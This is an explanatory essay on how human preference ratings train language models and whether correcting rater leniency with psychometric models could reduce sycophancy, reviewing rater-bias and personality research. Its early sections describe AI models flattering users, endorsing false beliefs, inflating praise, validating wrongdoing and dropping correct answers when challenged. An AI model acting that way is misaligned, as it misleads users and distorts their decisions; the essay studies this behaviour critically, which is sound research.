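# Correcting rater leniency in human feedback to reduce learned sycophancy

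## How human ratings train a language model, and what sycophancy is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from people's opinions of their answers. Developers collect several answers from a model, ask people which ones they prefer, and train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The trained models are useful, but they also tend to flatter users and agree with users' mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy.

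The people who rate a language model's answers may be partly responsible for its sycophancy. Some raters are too generous, such as a manager who rates every employee excellent or an examiner who gives high marks too easily. Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has statistical methods that estimate each rater's generosity and correct for it. One proposal is to apply these corrections to ratings of language models' answers, in the hope that the models learn less flattery. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how the ratings affect training.

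### The training pipeline

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe the training sequence that most developers now follow. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate curated examples of instructions paired with good responses. Preference training then uses people's judgements of the model's own answers. Some developers add a further stage of practice on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Researchers most often trace sycophancy to preference training, though Yang and colleagues dispute that it is the main source.

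In preference training by RLHF, developers first collect two or more answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. Raters judge the answers, and developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one standard design, a language model with an extra component on top that outputs a single number instead of text.

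In the last step, the language model writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgements guides a much larger amount of training. Any quirks the reward model has learned from those judgements also influence this training. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because maximising the score without limit produces strange text that the reward model overrates.

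Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate reward model. Zhong and colleagues explain that the reward is then implicit in the probabilities the language model assigns to its answers. This method depends just as much on the raters' judgements.

Developers ask people to judge answers, rather than write good ones for the model to copy, because judging is far easier, Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. Developers mostly buy these judgements from specialist vendors, who employ the raters and give them long written instructions. A small contract costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks, and the buyer often discards much of the early data because its quality is too poor. Lambert also mentions a question he credits to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether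 the person who writes the prompt should also choose between the answers. Someone who has just told the model their opinion may not be the best person to decide whether it was right to agree.

Besides using paid workers, companies sometimes show ordinary users two answers side by side and record which one they choose. Language models now do some of the rating too. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and machine raters for the newest models, but people are still involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. But Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it, which makes the raters hard to study from outside.

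### Three ways to record a judgement

Suppose a user pastes in a business plan for a bakery and asks whether it is ready to show the bank. The plan assumes 400 customers a day from the first week without explaining the figure. The model produces two answers. The frank answer says the plan is clearly written, warns that the bank will ask where the 400 comes from, and suggests counting customers at similar shops. The flattering answer congratulates the user on an impressive plan and says it is ready.

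In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees both answers and says which is better. In many interfaces, the rater also says how much better it is. Lambert gives two examples, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that allows no tie. If a rater marks the frank answer as slightly better, developers usually drop the "slightly" and keep only which answer won.

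With a numerical score, the rater sees one answer at a time and places it on a scale, say from 1 to 7. The same rater might give the frank answer a 6 and the flattering answer a 5.

A thumbs up or down is cruder still. Lambert calls it "a single bit" in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book. It is common in products, where a user can click it in passing. A rater who would have scored the answers 6 and 5 could easily give both a thumbs up, leaving no record that they preferred the frank answer.

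Scores and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes are absolute ratings because each rates one answer on its own. Developers can turn scores into pairs by matching two answers to the same prompt, one scored high and the other lower, and some algorithms learn from thumbs votes directly. But according to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons and keeps the scores as supplementary information.

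### From choices to scores

A comparison records only who won, while a reward model has to output a number. The bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every answer has a score r, and the chance that answer a beats answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

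The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the frank answer scores 1.2 and the flattering answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the frank answer about 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The scores are measured in logits, the unit of log-odds, so a lead of 0.8 means odds of e^0.8, or roughly 2.2 to 1. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction.

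The reward model learns scores such as the frank answer's 1.2 from the raters' choices, starting from more or less arbitrary values. For each pair, the training algorithm pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability that the reward model had given to the other outcome. With the scores above, the reward model gives the frank answer a 0.69 probability of winning, so a rater who picks it produces a push of 0.31. A rater who picks the flattering answer produces a push of 0.69 in the opposite direction.

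These pushes balance when the predicted share of wins matches the real one. If 69 raters in 100 prefer the frank answer, the gap settles at 0.8 logits in its favour. If 60 in 100 prefer the flattering answer, the gap settles at ln(60/40), about 0.4 logits, in that answer's favour, and training then pushes the language model towards congratulating people on their untested assumptions. No step requires anyone to check the winning answer against the facts. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative.

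Real reward models are neural networks that compute a score from the text of an answer, rather than storing a separate score for every answer. Judgements about bakery plans therefore also affect the scores of cover letters and poems that no rater has seen. Reward models are used because they generalize in this way, but the same process could spread a preference for flattery well beyond the prompts where raters showed it.

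### What counts as sycophancy

In everyday English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to get something out of them. Nearly all the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) include that motive. AI researchers set the motive aside and look at behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, define sycophancy as excessive agreement, flattery or validation. Agreement is not excessive when it is accurate, as when a model tells users that their correct sums are correct. Sycophancy can therefore be defined as a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user when doing so is inaccurate or shows poor judgement. It takes several forms, and a model prone to one may show little of another.

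A sycophantic model may agree with a user's false belief. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) gives the example of a model confirming a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model might also do this because it lacks the correct information, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question.

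Echoing a user's opinions is closely related, though the question may have no right answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work in which Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer their user preferred. Their test gives the model a user's background and convictions and asks it to choose between two positions. Yang and colleagues ran it on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and the finished versions sided with the user in 92 to 94% of the answers that took a side. A model that ignored the user's views would presumably side with the user about half the time.

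**Caving when challenged.** The model gives a correct answer, then abandons it when the user objects. Yang and colleagues used a test called SycEval, in which the user's objections escalate from simple disagreement to an argument backed by a citation. The same three models abandoned correct answers for incorrect ones at rates of 43 to 68%. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower figures for a different set of models. A bare "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, and false counter-claims turned correct answers into wrong ones at rates of 13 to 27.5%. Changing an answer is not a fault when the user has a valid point, and SycEval separately counts changes from wrong answers to right ones.

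**Inflated praise.** A model can tell users they are wrong and still call them brilliant, so Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure praise separately from agreement. They estimate how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and what one would expect of the person, and count any praise beyond that as inflated. For example, getting a simple sum right warrants some praise for a five-year-old but not for an engineer.

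By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, against 15.1% for GPT-5.4 and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied more by subject than by model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste, and two teachers with more than 30 years in the classroom agreed only moderately about which responses praised too much (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

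Emotional validation is often the right response to an upset user, but it becomes sycophantic when a model offers it uncritically. Suppose a user says they are furious with a colleague, and the model replies that they are absolutely right to be and that anyone would feel the same. *Alignment Without Understanding* uses this example to show how a model can reinforce an emotion without endorsing any false claim. The model encourages the user's anger without any information about its cause. Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI also affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

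Nearly all language models in 2026 show some form of sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 30 decision problems, once from a user leaning one way and once from a user leaning the other. Every model, on average, offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The problem's merits cannot explain this tilt, because the problem stayed the same when the leaning changed. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant increase or decrease in the tilt since 2024.

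Anthropic is more upbeat about its own models. It reported in June that sycophancy was ["markedly improved"]

 in Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison that Anthropic drew was with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested. In September Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less sycophantic overall than the company's earlier models, on the basis of about 4,100 simulated sessions that another Claude model scored. The two accounts are compatible. One company's models can improve while the market average stays put, and a count of arguments for and against a decision measures something narrower than Anthropic's category, which covers unprompted excessive praise, agreement and contrition.

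### The proposal in five premises

The psychometric proposal offers an explanation for part of this behaviour and a remedy based on that explanation. It rests on five premises, each dependent on the ones before it.

1. **Raters differ in leniency, and agreeable raters are more lenient.** Leniency is a tendency to score everything higher than its quality warrants. Agreeableness is one of the Big Five personality traits, the standard set in personality psychology, and it covers being cooperative, trusting and averse to conflict. Someone who dislikes giving offence, the thought goes, will also dislike giving a 2 out of 7.

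2. **Leniency enters the training signal.** The generosity of a lenient rater has to survive the conversion of judgements into reward-model scores, whether those judgements began as comparisons, numbers or thumbs.

3. **Once there, it favours flattery.** It is not enough for lenient raters to push all scores up. The flattering answer about the bakery has to gain more from their generosity than the frank answer does.

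4. **A statistical model of the raters can remove it.** The main candidate is the many-facet Rasch model, which examination researchers use to separate the quality of a piece of work from the severity of whoever marked it. A developer would estimate both from the ratings and train the reward model on the quality alone.

5. **Removing it makes the trained model less sycophantic.** The correction has to carry through from the reward model's scores to the language model's behaviour, so that the next user with an untested bakery plan hears about the 400 customers.

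## What leniency is, and how it differs from other rater errors

The proposal assumes that raters differ in leniency, which psychologists have studied for about a century. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) trace the word "lenient" to a 1929 paper on raters whose scores were well above the middle of the scale. The word "severe", for the opposite habit, followed two years later. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 studies from the 1970s and found that researchers no longer agreed on what leniency was. Some used the word for scores higher than a person's behaviour warranted, others for any average above the scale's midpoint, and others for a difference in level between sets of ratings.

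This proposal requires defining leniency relative to the quality of the work. A lenient rater scores everything higher than it deserves, and a severe rater scores everything lower. A rater who gives high scores to excellent work is therefore not lenient, nor is one who is generous only to certain kinds of answer.

### Three raters, three errors

Suppose the chatbot produces four answers to the question about the bakery plan, and three raters score them from 1 to 7. Suppose also that we know the score each answer deserves, though in practice nobody does.

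| Answer | Warranted | Ruth | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, with useful advice | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Frank but vague | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Flattering, with some useful advice | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Flattering and nothing else | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

Ruth is lenient. She adds a point to every answer and still ranks them correctly.

Omar's error is centrality, a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. His average is exactly right, but he scores good answers too low and poor ones too high. A rater with the opposite error, extremity, would give the same four answers 7s and 1s. According to Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for software that analyses ratings, one symptom of centrality is that the rater's scores follow the statistical model's predictions too closely.

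Researchers often confuse centrality with range restriction, which means bunching scores together anywhere on the scale. Saal and colleagues recommend keeping the terms separate. A rater who gives everything a 6 or 7 on a 7-point scale has a restricted range, but the scores are far from the centre. Very lenient raters tend to score this way because the scale leaves them no higher score for the best answers.

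Ines scores the frank answers correctly and adds two points to the flattering ones. This is differential rater functioning, in which a rater's severity changes with the kind of answer. It can involve any kind of answer, such as long answers or answers with bullet points. Ines's form of it is a flattery preference.

Two other errors would not show up in this table. Halo is a failure to judge criteria separately, so it needs at least two of them. A rater charmed by an answer's tone might give it a 7 for tone and then an undeserved 6 for accuracy. Halo can also lower scores, when one bad impression drags down every criterion. Saal and colleagues pass on a distinction between a strong version, in which the overall impression overrides evidence the rater has, and a weaker one, in which it affects the rating only where the evidence is unclear. The weaker version seems quite likely with chatbots.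 A rater who does not know whether 400 customers a day is realistic may rate the answer's accuracy by its pleasant tone.

Drift is a change in a rater's severity over time, so detecting it requires scores from more than one occasion. Lunz (2007), in *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model*, looked for it in three annual rounds of a medical oral examination. Of the 115 examiners who graded in at least two rounds, only one changed significantly, from very lenient to more severe. At the 95% confidence level she used, one would expect about six significant changes by chance. But these examiners were trained, many were very experienced, and they used standardised questions. Someone rating chatbot answers on a six-week contract may be less consistent.

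### Ways of measuring leniency

The most common measure of leniency in the studies Saal and colleagues reviewed compared a rater's average score with the midpoint of the scale. This assumes that the work being rated is middling on average, but employers spend a lot of money on hiring and training to make it better than that. A high average therefore doesn't by itself show leniency. Similarly, a rater who averages 5.5 out of 7 on answers from a good language model may be scoring them accurately.

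The problem is worst when all the raters score a single person, as students do when they evaluate a teacher. Saal and colleagues point out that a high average could then mean lenient students or an exceptional teacher, and there is no way to tell which from the scores. Thumbs votes from chatbot users have a similar weakness because each user votes on their own conversations. A user who gives a thumbs up 95% of the time may be easy to please or may ask easy questions.

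A less common measure is skewness, the lopsidedness of a rater's scores. If most scores are near the top of the scale and a few are much lower, researchers infer leniency. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, notes that this inference assumes that true performance is spread symmetrically and that every rater judges work of similar quality. Skewness can also miss leniency altogether. Each of Ruth's four scores is one point higher than warranted, but their skewness is zero, the same as that of the warranted scores.

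McNeal's gold standard is to compare the ratings with true performance, which researchers have to estimate. One study he describes compared students' ratings of their own class participation with a count of how often they took part. Other researchers average the scores of several experts who observe the work under ideal conditions. But anyone with a good objective measure hardly needs raters, and experts can be biased too. For language models, this approach is easiest when a question has a checkable answer, such as what the capital of Australia is, and harder for a request like the bakery plan.

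The remaining option is to compare raters with one another. Researchers can use the average of several raters' scores in place of the true score, or fit a model that estimates each rater's severity, such as the many-facet Rasch model. Either way, the raters need to have scored the same work, or at least work of comparable quality. Otherwise, a rater who happened to receive the best answers will look lenient.

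Lunz's model gave each examiner a severity parameter, and in the first round these ranged from −1.78 to 1.55 logits, a gap of 3.33. In this model, a gap that size makes a candidate's odds of receiving the higher of two neighbouring marks about 28 times greater with the most lenient examiner than with the most severe. The spread was nearly as wide or wider in the other two rounds, despite the training. So raters can differ greatly in leniency, and keep differing in the same way for years.

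The choice of leniency measure can reverse a study's conclusion. In an experiment by Saal and colleagues, police sergeants rated their subordinates on two types of form. One type appeared less affected by leniency when the researchers looked at average scores or differences between raters, but the other did when they looked at skewness.

### Relative and absolute leniency

These measures give different results partly because they measure different things. Relative leniency is how generous one rater is compared with the others, while absolute leniency is how generous the raters are as a group compared with the truth.

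Leniency and disagreement between raters can occur separately. Saal and colleagues imagine half the raters scoring consistently high and the other half consistently low. The overall average lands near the midpoint, which suggests no leniency, even though the raters differ greatly from one another. The reverse would happen if Omar and Ines were replaced with two raters who score exactly as Ruth does. All three raters would then average 5 and agree perfectly, but each would be a point too high.

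Comparing raters with one another shows only relative leniency. Lunz set the centre of her scale at zero in every round, as analysts using these models usually do, so each examiner's number is their distance from the average examiner. The average would have been zero even if the whole panel had been far too generous.

Agreement between raters is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, point out that two raters may share a bias as well as an insight. An outlier may also be right. For example, a rater who scores the flattering bakery answer two points below everyone else may be the only one who noticed the 400 customers.

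### How much of a job rating reflects the rater

The largest studies of rater differences come from the workplace. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of about 4,500 managers in two samples. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. The study divided the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ, among its possible causes. The individual rater's tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one sample and 53% in the other, while the manager's actual performance accounted for 21% and 25%.

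Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, argued that the statistical method behind those figures overstated the effect of performance and understated the effect of the rater's position as a boss, peer or subordinate. They used a different method on two samples, one of 22,420 managers. The individual rater's share hardly changed, at 55%, but the share for position rose to 22% and the share for performance fell to about 10%.

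*The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2020) compares these results with others, including those from a 2015 study by O'Neill and colleagues. The table groups the results under four headings.

| Share of variance (%) | Individual rater | Rater's position | Person rated | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scullen and colleagues, sample 1 | 62 | 9 | 21 | 11 |
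| Scullen and colleagues, sample 2 | 53 | 7 | 25 | 18 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 55 | 22 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 50 | not estimated | 29 | 21 |

(Some of the published figures add up to slightly more than 100.)

Hoffman and colleagues explain that the rater's share covers anything that makes one person's ratings of a manager rise and fall together without matching other people's. This includes leniency, halo, and an honest overall impression that other raters happen not to share, so the first column does not show that leniency alone makes up more than half of a job rating.

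O'Neill and colleagues split the rater's share of the variance into three parts. About 23% of the variance came from some raters scoring everyone higher than other raters did, which is relative leniency. Another 25% came from particular raters favouring or disfavouring particular people, and the last 2% came from raters being easier on some aspects of performance than others. McNeal cites two further studies, one of police and nurses and one of doctors, in which leniency and severity accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance.

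Even this depends on what else an analysis includes. Jackson and colleagues studied two new sets of ratings from British companies and estimated the effects of position and individual rater in the same analysis. All rater effects combined accounted for only 17% of the variance in one set and 6% in the other, while position accounted for 53% and 31%. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues then looked at supervisors alone in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. With position held constant, general leniency accounted for 17 to 22% of the variance in the first set, and supervisors' views of particular people for another 26 to 34%. Leniency seems to account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variance among raters in similar positions.

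Researchers also disagree about whether all this rater variance is error. Some, including Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, treat it as error made up of leniency, halo and various kinds of noise. Others, including Murphy and DeShon, reply that raters see different sides of a person. If one supervisor watches an employee with clients and another watches the same employee manage deliveries, they may give different ratings and both be right.

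Lance and colleagues defend the second view with evidence from US Air Force mechanics. They tested whether differences between supervisors', peers' and mechanics' own ratings were related to outside measures such as aptitude, job knowledge and experience, which they should not be if the differences were pure bias. Half of the 16 correlations were significant in the predicted direction. This is decent evidence that a rater's position carries information, though it is less informative about differences between two raters in the same position. For those, Jackson and colleagues borrowed a rough estimate from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do several exercises. If a bit over a third of the systematic rater variance were valid, the reliability of supervisors' overall ratings would rise from about 0.50 to as much as 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

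The dispute is mainly about raters' views of particular people. An extra point for everybody is harder to defend as an insight, unless the rater really does have a better team. Raters of chatbot answers also read the same text, so they can't disagree because they saw different behaviour, though they can still differ in what they know. A former bank lending officer and a student might reasonably score the bakery answers differently, and a correction that treated every difference as error would discard the lending officer's expertise.

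### Leniency against a preference for flattery

Ruth and Ines are a good test of the definitions because each gave one 3, one 4, one 6 and one 7. Both average 5, a point above the warranted 4, and no measure based only on the spread of their scores could tell them apart. They differ in which answers got which scores. Ruth ranked all four correctly, while Ines put the flattering advice above the frank advice and the empty compliment above the vague but honest reply.

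Changing the mix of answers would show the difference between Ruth and Ines. Ruth would rate any batch one point too high. Ines would rate a batch of only flattering answers two points too high, but she would rate a batch of only frank ones accurately. She looks lenient on average only because half the answers she saw were flattering.

Suppose a developer notices that both averages are high and subtracts a point from every score. Ruth's scores become 6, 3, 5 and 2, which are all correct. Ines's become 5, 2, 6 and 3. The correction brings her average to the right value, 4, but she still prefers the flattering answer in both pairs by the same margin as before, and the frank answers now score lower than they deserve.

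A real rater could easily be lenient and also favor flattery, adding one point to every answer and another two for a compliment. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to know which answers are flattering and estimate how each rater treats them. Even that would work only if raters differed in how they treat flattery. If Ruth and Omar added two points for it, as Ines does, comparing the three would not reveal their shared preference.

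## Whether agreeable people rate more leniently

According to the proposal, agreeable people rate more leniently. Psychologists have tested this idea on students, office managers and estate agents. Most of these studies support it, but agreeableness explains only a small part of why some raters are more lenient than others.

### Correlations between personality and ratings

Bernardin, Cooke and Villanova (2000), in *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as predictors of rating leniency*, compared the Big Five traits of 111 students with the ratings they gave their peers. As predicted, more agreeable students tended to give higher ratings, and more conscientious students tended to give lower ones. The level of a student's ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with agreeableness and −0.37 with conscientiousness. Agreeableness therefore accounted for about 11% of the variance in rating level (0.33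 squared). Students who were high in agreeableness and low in conscientiousness gave the highest ratings.

The pattern also appeared among working managers. Kane, Bernardin and colleagues (2015), in *Rater Rating-Level Bias and Accuracy in Performance Appraisals*, studied 125 associate store managers at a large American retailer, who rated their subordinates, peers and bosses under high and low accountability. The most lenient managers were more agreeable, less assertive and less competent at managing performance. Managers who were lenient in one situation tended to be lenient in the other. But managers with very low agreeableness and those with very high agreeableness both did badly on one measure of accuracy, so disagreeable people are not necessarily better raters. McNeal reports that agreeableness mattered in this study only when accountability was low, whereas the study's abstract reports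 a relationship across situations.

Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017), in *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, studied anonymous ratings that 72 agents at a Hong Kong estate agency gave their colleagues during a workshop. Because a rater might give high scores to colleagues who deserved them, the researchers measured the gap between an agent's scores for a colleague and the average from that colleague's other raters.

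Leniency correlated with agreeableness at 0.24, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.45, so the true figure could be close to zero. Agreeableness no longer predicted leniency once the analysis included the other traits, gender and rank. The questionnaire may partly explain these weak results, because its agreeableness scale had a reliability of only 0.49, and measurement noise makes any real relationship look weaker. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, giving 0.24 / 0.7, or about 0.34. That is close to the students' figure, but it is still a rough estimate from 72 people.

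Harari, Rudolph and Laginess combined 21 studies in a 2015 meta-analysis. According to McNeal, they estimated that ratings correlated at 0.25 with agreeableness and at 0.12 with both extraversion and emotional stability. The correlation with conscientiousness was 0.10, in the opposite direction from what Bernardin and his colleagues had found, and conscientiousness made no difference once the analysis included the other traits. According to Diaz (2024) in *Personality and rater bias*, a commentary that cites the same meta-analysis, the five traits together explained between 6% and 22% of the variance in ratings.

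A correlation of 0.25 means that a rater whose agreeableness is one standard deviation above average gives scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If scores for chatbot answers have a standard deviation of one point on the 7-point scale, this rater would add a quarter of a point. Ruth adds a whole point to every answer. If agreeableness were her only reason, she would have to be four standard deviations more agreeable than average, which almost nobody is.

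Some studies found no significant effect. In *Leniency Bias in the Performance Appraisal Process* (Chambers, 2003), 332 students worked in small groups to choose supplies after an imaginary plane crash. Each group included a young man secretly working for the experimenter. He chose items such as jumper cables and a video rental card, and avoided contributing to the discussion. The other students then rated him from 1 to 100. The students' agreeableness had no significant overall effect on their ratings of his cooperation, contributions or general performance. His behavior may have made it easy for even agreeable students to mark him down, since 96% of the students said he had treated the experiment as a joke.

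Marmet (2015), in *The Impact of Rater Personality and Purpose of Appraisal on Performance Ratings*, studied real appraisals by 138 managers at a consumer products company. No personality trait had a significant overall effect on the ratings, although the effects of several traits depended on whether the ratings were for employees' development or for administrative decisions. Both null results come from doctoral dissertations, while many of the positive ones come from a small group of researchers who often publish together. The true correlation could therefore be somewhat below 0.25, but probably not zero.

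The proposed correction relies only on the raters' scores, so it works the same way whether a generous rater is agreeable, tired or new to the job. Personality would matter much more if a developer chose raters by questionnaire. But with a correlation of 0.25, agreeableness accounts for about 6% of the variance in ratings, so selecting on it would leave most differences in leniency in place.

### An experiment with a poor performer

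Correlations cannot show why agreeable raters are lenient, and earlier studies had conflicting results on whether they are lenient towards poor performers. In 2005 Yun and colleagues found that agreeableness affected ratings most when raters expected to give feedback face to face, but that it did not reliably predict leniency towards poor performers. They suggested that people who have clearly done badly know it, so raters don't expect them to argue. In 2009 Bernardin, Tyler and Villanova reported that agreeable raters were more lenient at every level of performance.

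Randall and Sharples, in *The impact of rater agreeableness and rating context on the evaluation of poor performance*, tested this with 230 British government employees who administered welfare benefits, all junior managers or above. The researchers told participants that they would be trying out an appraisal system for a small manufacturing company by rating one of its managers. After an hour of training, participants read a report of just over half a page on how this manager had mishandled a situation at work. They then rated him from 1 to 9 on initiative, maximising profits and protecting employees' well-being.

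Because everyone read the same report, the experiment is a cleaner test of relative leniency than most workplace studies.

The researchers randomly assigned 210 of the employees to six groups of 35. These groups met the supposed manager, a 24-year-old man who smiled but did not speak, and expected to give him their feedback in person. They also read his assessment of his own work, in which he admitted it was poor, called it satisfactory or called it excellent, depending on the group. Half the groups also expected to work with him again. The remaining 20 employees formed a control group, which did not expect to give feedback in person.

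The table shows the average rating in each of the six groups, taken across the three qualities.

| The manager's view of his own work | No further work together expected | Further work together expected |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (accurate) | 1.58 | 1.93 |
| Satisfactory | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| Excellent | 2.44 | 2.82 |

The control group's average was 1.75, close to the 1.67 that a panel of human resources managers had set for the accurate self-assessment. Ratings rose with the manager's opinion of himself and were higher when raters expected to see him again. But even the most generous group still rated him poorly, at less than 3 out of 9.

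Agreeableness had the largest effect. Its correlations with the three ratings were between 0.37 and 0.49. Randall and Sharples calculated partial eta squared, the share of the variance a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. For the three ratings added together, it was 0.39 for agreeableness, 0.30 for the manager's self-assessment and 0.23 for expecting to work with him again. These shares can't be added together because each has a different base. All the factors together explained 58% of the variance.

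The three effects were almost independent. Agreeable raters gave higher scores to begin with, and an inflated self-assessment or the prospect of working together raised everyone's scores by roughly similar amounts. The most agreeable raters gave significantly higher scores than the control group in five of the six conditions, and the least agreeable did so in none. This could happen even if the pressure affected everyone equally, because agreeable raters were already closer to the threshold for significance. In a follow-up analysis of two conditions, though, the researchers found that agreeable raters responded slightly more to a mildly inflated self-assessment.

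The study may overstate the link between agreeableness and leniency. Participants filled in the personality questionnaire after rating the manager, and one of its 20 items was "I am easy to satisfy". Someone who has just given a generous rating may well agree with that statement, which comes close to describing leniency itself.

In the control group, agreeableness did not correlate significantly with ratings. Randall and Sharples conclude that it affects ratings only when raters expect to give feedback face to face. That would help AI developers, whose paid raters give no such feedback, but a control group of 20 people is too small to support the conclusion. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.4, similar to that in the other groups, a sample of 20 would fail to detect it more than half the time. The control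 group also varied less in agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 11.5 against 17.0, which makes any correlation smaller and harder to detect.

### Conflict, kindness or low effort

Randall and Sharples think agreeable raters are mainly trying to avoid conflict. A 2 will upset an employee who expects praise, and the rater may still have to work with him next month. Earlier evidence supports this. In *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort* (1993), 178 business students rated members of their groups on three projects and filled in a questionnaire about how uncomfortable they found appraisals. The more uncomfortable students rated more leniently. In the plane crash experiment, students who cared more about being liked gave the poor performer slightly higher marks on two of the three scales, though this explained only about 2% of the variance.

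This explanation has problems. Randall and Sharples never asked their raters why they gave the scores they did. If agreeable people were generous because they feared conflict, extra conflict should have affected them more than others, but for the most part it did not. The research on accountability is also hard to interpret. Harari and his colleagues found that personality had much less influence when managers had to justify their ratings, according to Lab Manager's *Supervisors personality traits can have an outsized influence on job performance appraisal* (2014). That fits conflict avoidance if managers justify their ratings to a superior who wants accuracy, but not if they have to defend a low score to the employee.

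Agreeable people may also rate leniently out of kindness. The Hong Kong agents rated their colleagues anonymously, and the ratings did not affect anyone's pay, so the agents had little conflict to avoid. Cheng, Hui and Cascio therefore attribute their leniency to genuine or habitual concern for other people. A kind rater might recognise poor work but score it higher to spare the person's feelings. Or the rater might honestly see more good in the work, and Cheng, Hui and Cascio suggest that amiable people notice more of their colleagues' desirable behaviour. Asking for a candid private score would help in the first case but not in the second, because the rater already believes the high score is accurate.

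Raters may also give lenient scores because it takes less effort. A rater who doesn't want to think hard about each item can give 4s and 5s out of 5 all the way down the form. The Hong Kong study offers some support for this. Agents who rated colleagues generously also rated themselves generously, with a correlation of 0.55, and a high self-rating on a confidential form avoids no conflict. The correlation stayed between 0.52 and 0.56 when the researchers controlled for each of the Big Five traits in turn, so personality did not explain it, and some people may just use the top of the scale more.

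If low effort were the main cause of leniency, conscientious people should be less lenient. The students in the 2000 study fit that prediction, but the estate agents did not. Their conscientiousness correlated with leniency towards others at 0.24, the same as their agreeableness. The meta-analysis also found a slightly positive relationship between conscientiousness and leniency. Low effort probably accounts for some lenient ratings, but there isn't much evidence that it explains why agreeable people give them.

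### From employees to chatbot answers

None of these studies involved people rating a language model's answers, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for conflict avoidance, because a paid rater normally never meets the person who wrote the prompt and has no working relationship with the model to protect. A rater also has less reason to raise a score out of mercy, because the model will not lose its job. Cheng, Hui and Cascio cite Uber riders who said they gave drivers higher scores because a driver whose average fell below 4.6 out of 5 risked removal from the service. McNeal cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings used for development or research.

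A habit of using the top of the scale could carry over from appraisals to chatbot ratings more easily than kindness, since the habit doesn't depend on who receives the score. In an appraisal, a kind rater gives a higher score to the employee, whose feelings are at stake. With chatbots, the rater scores the model's answer but the feelings at stake are the user's, so the rater's kindness could be directed at the model or the user.

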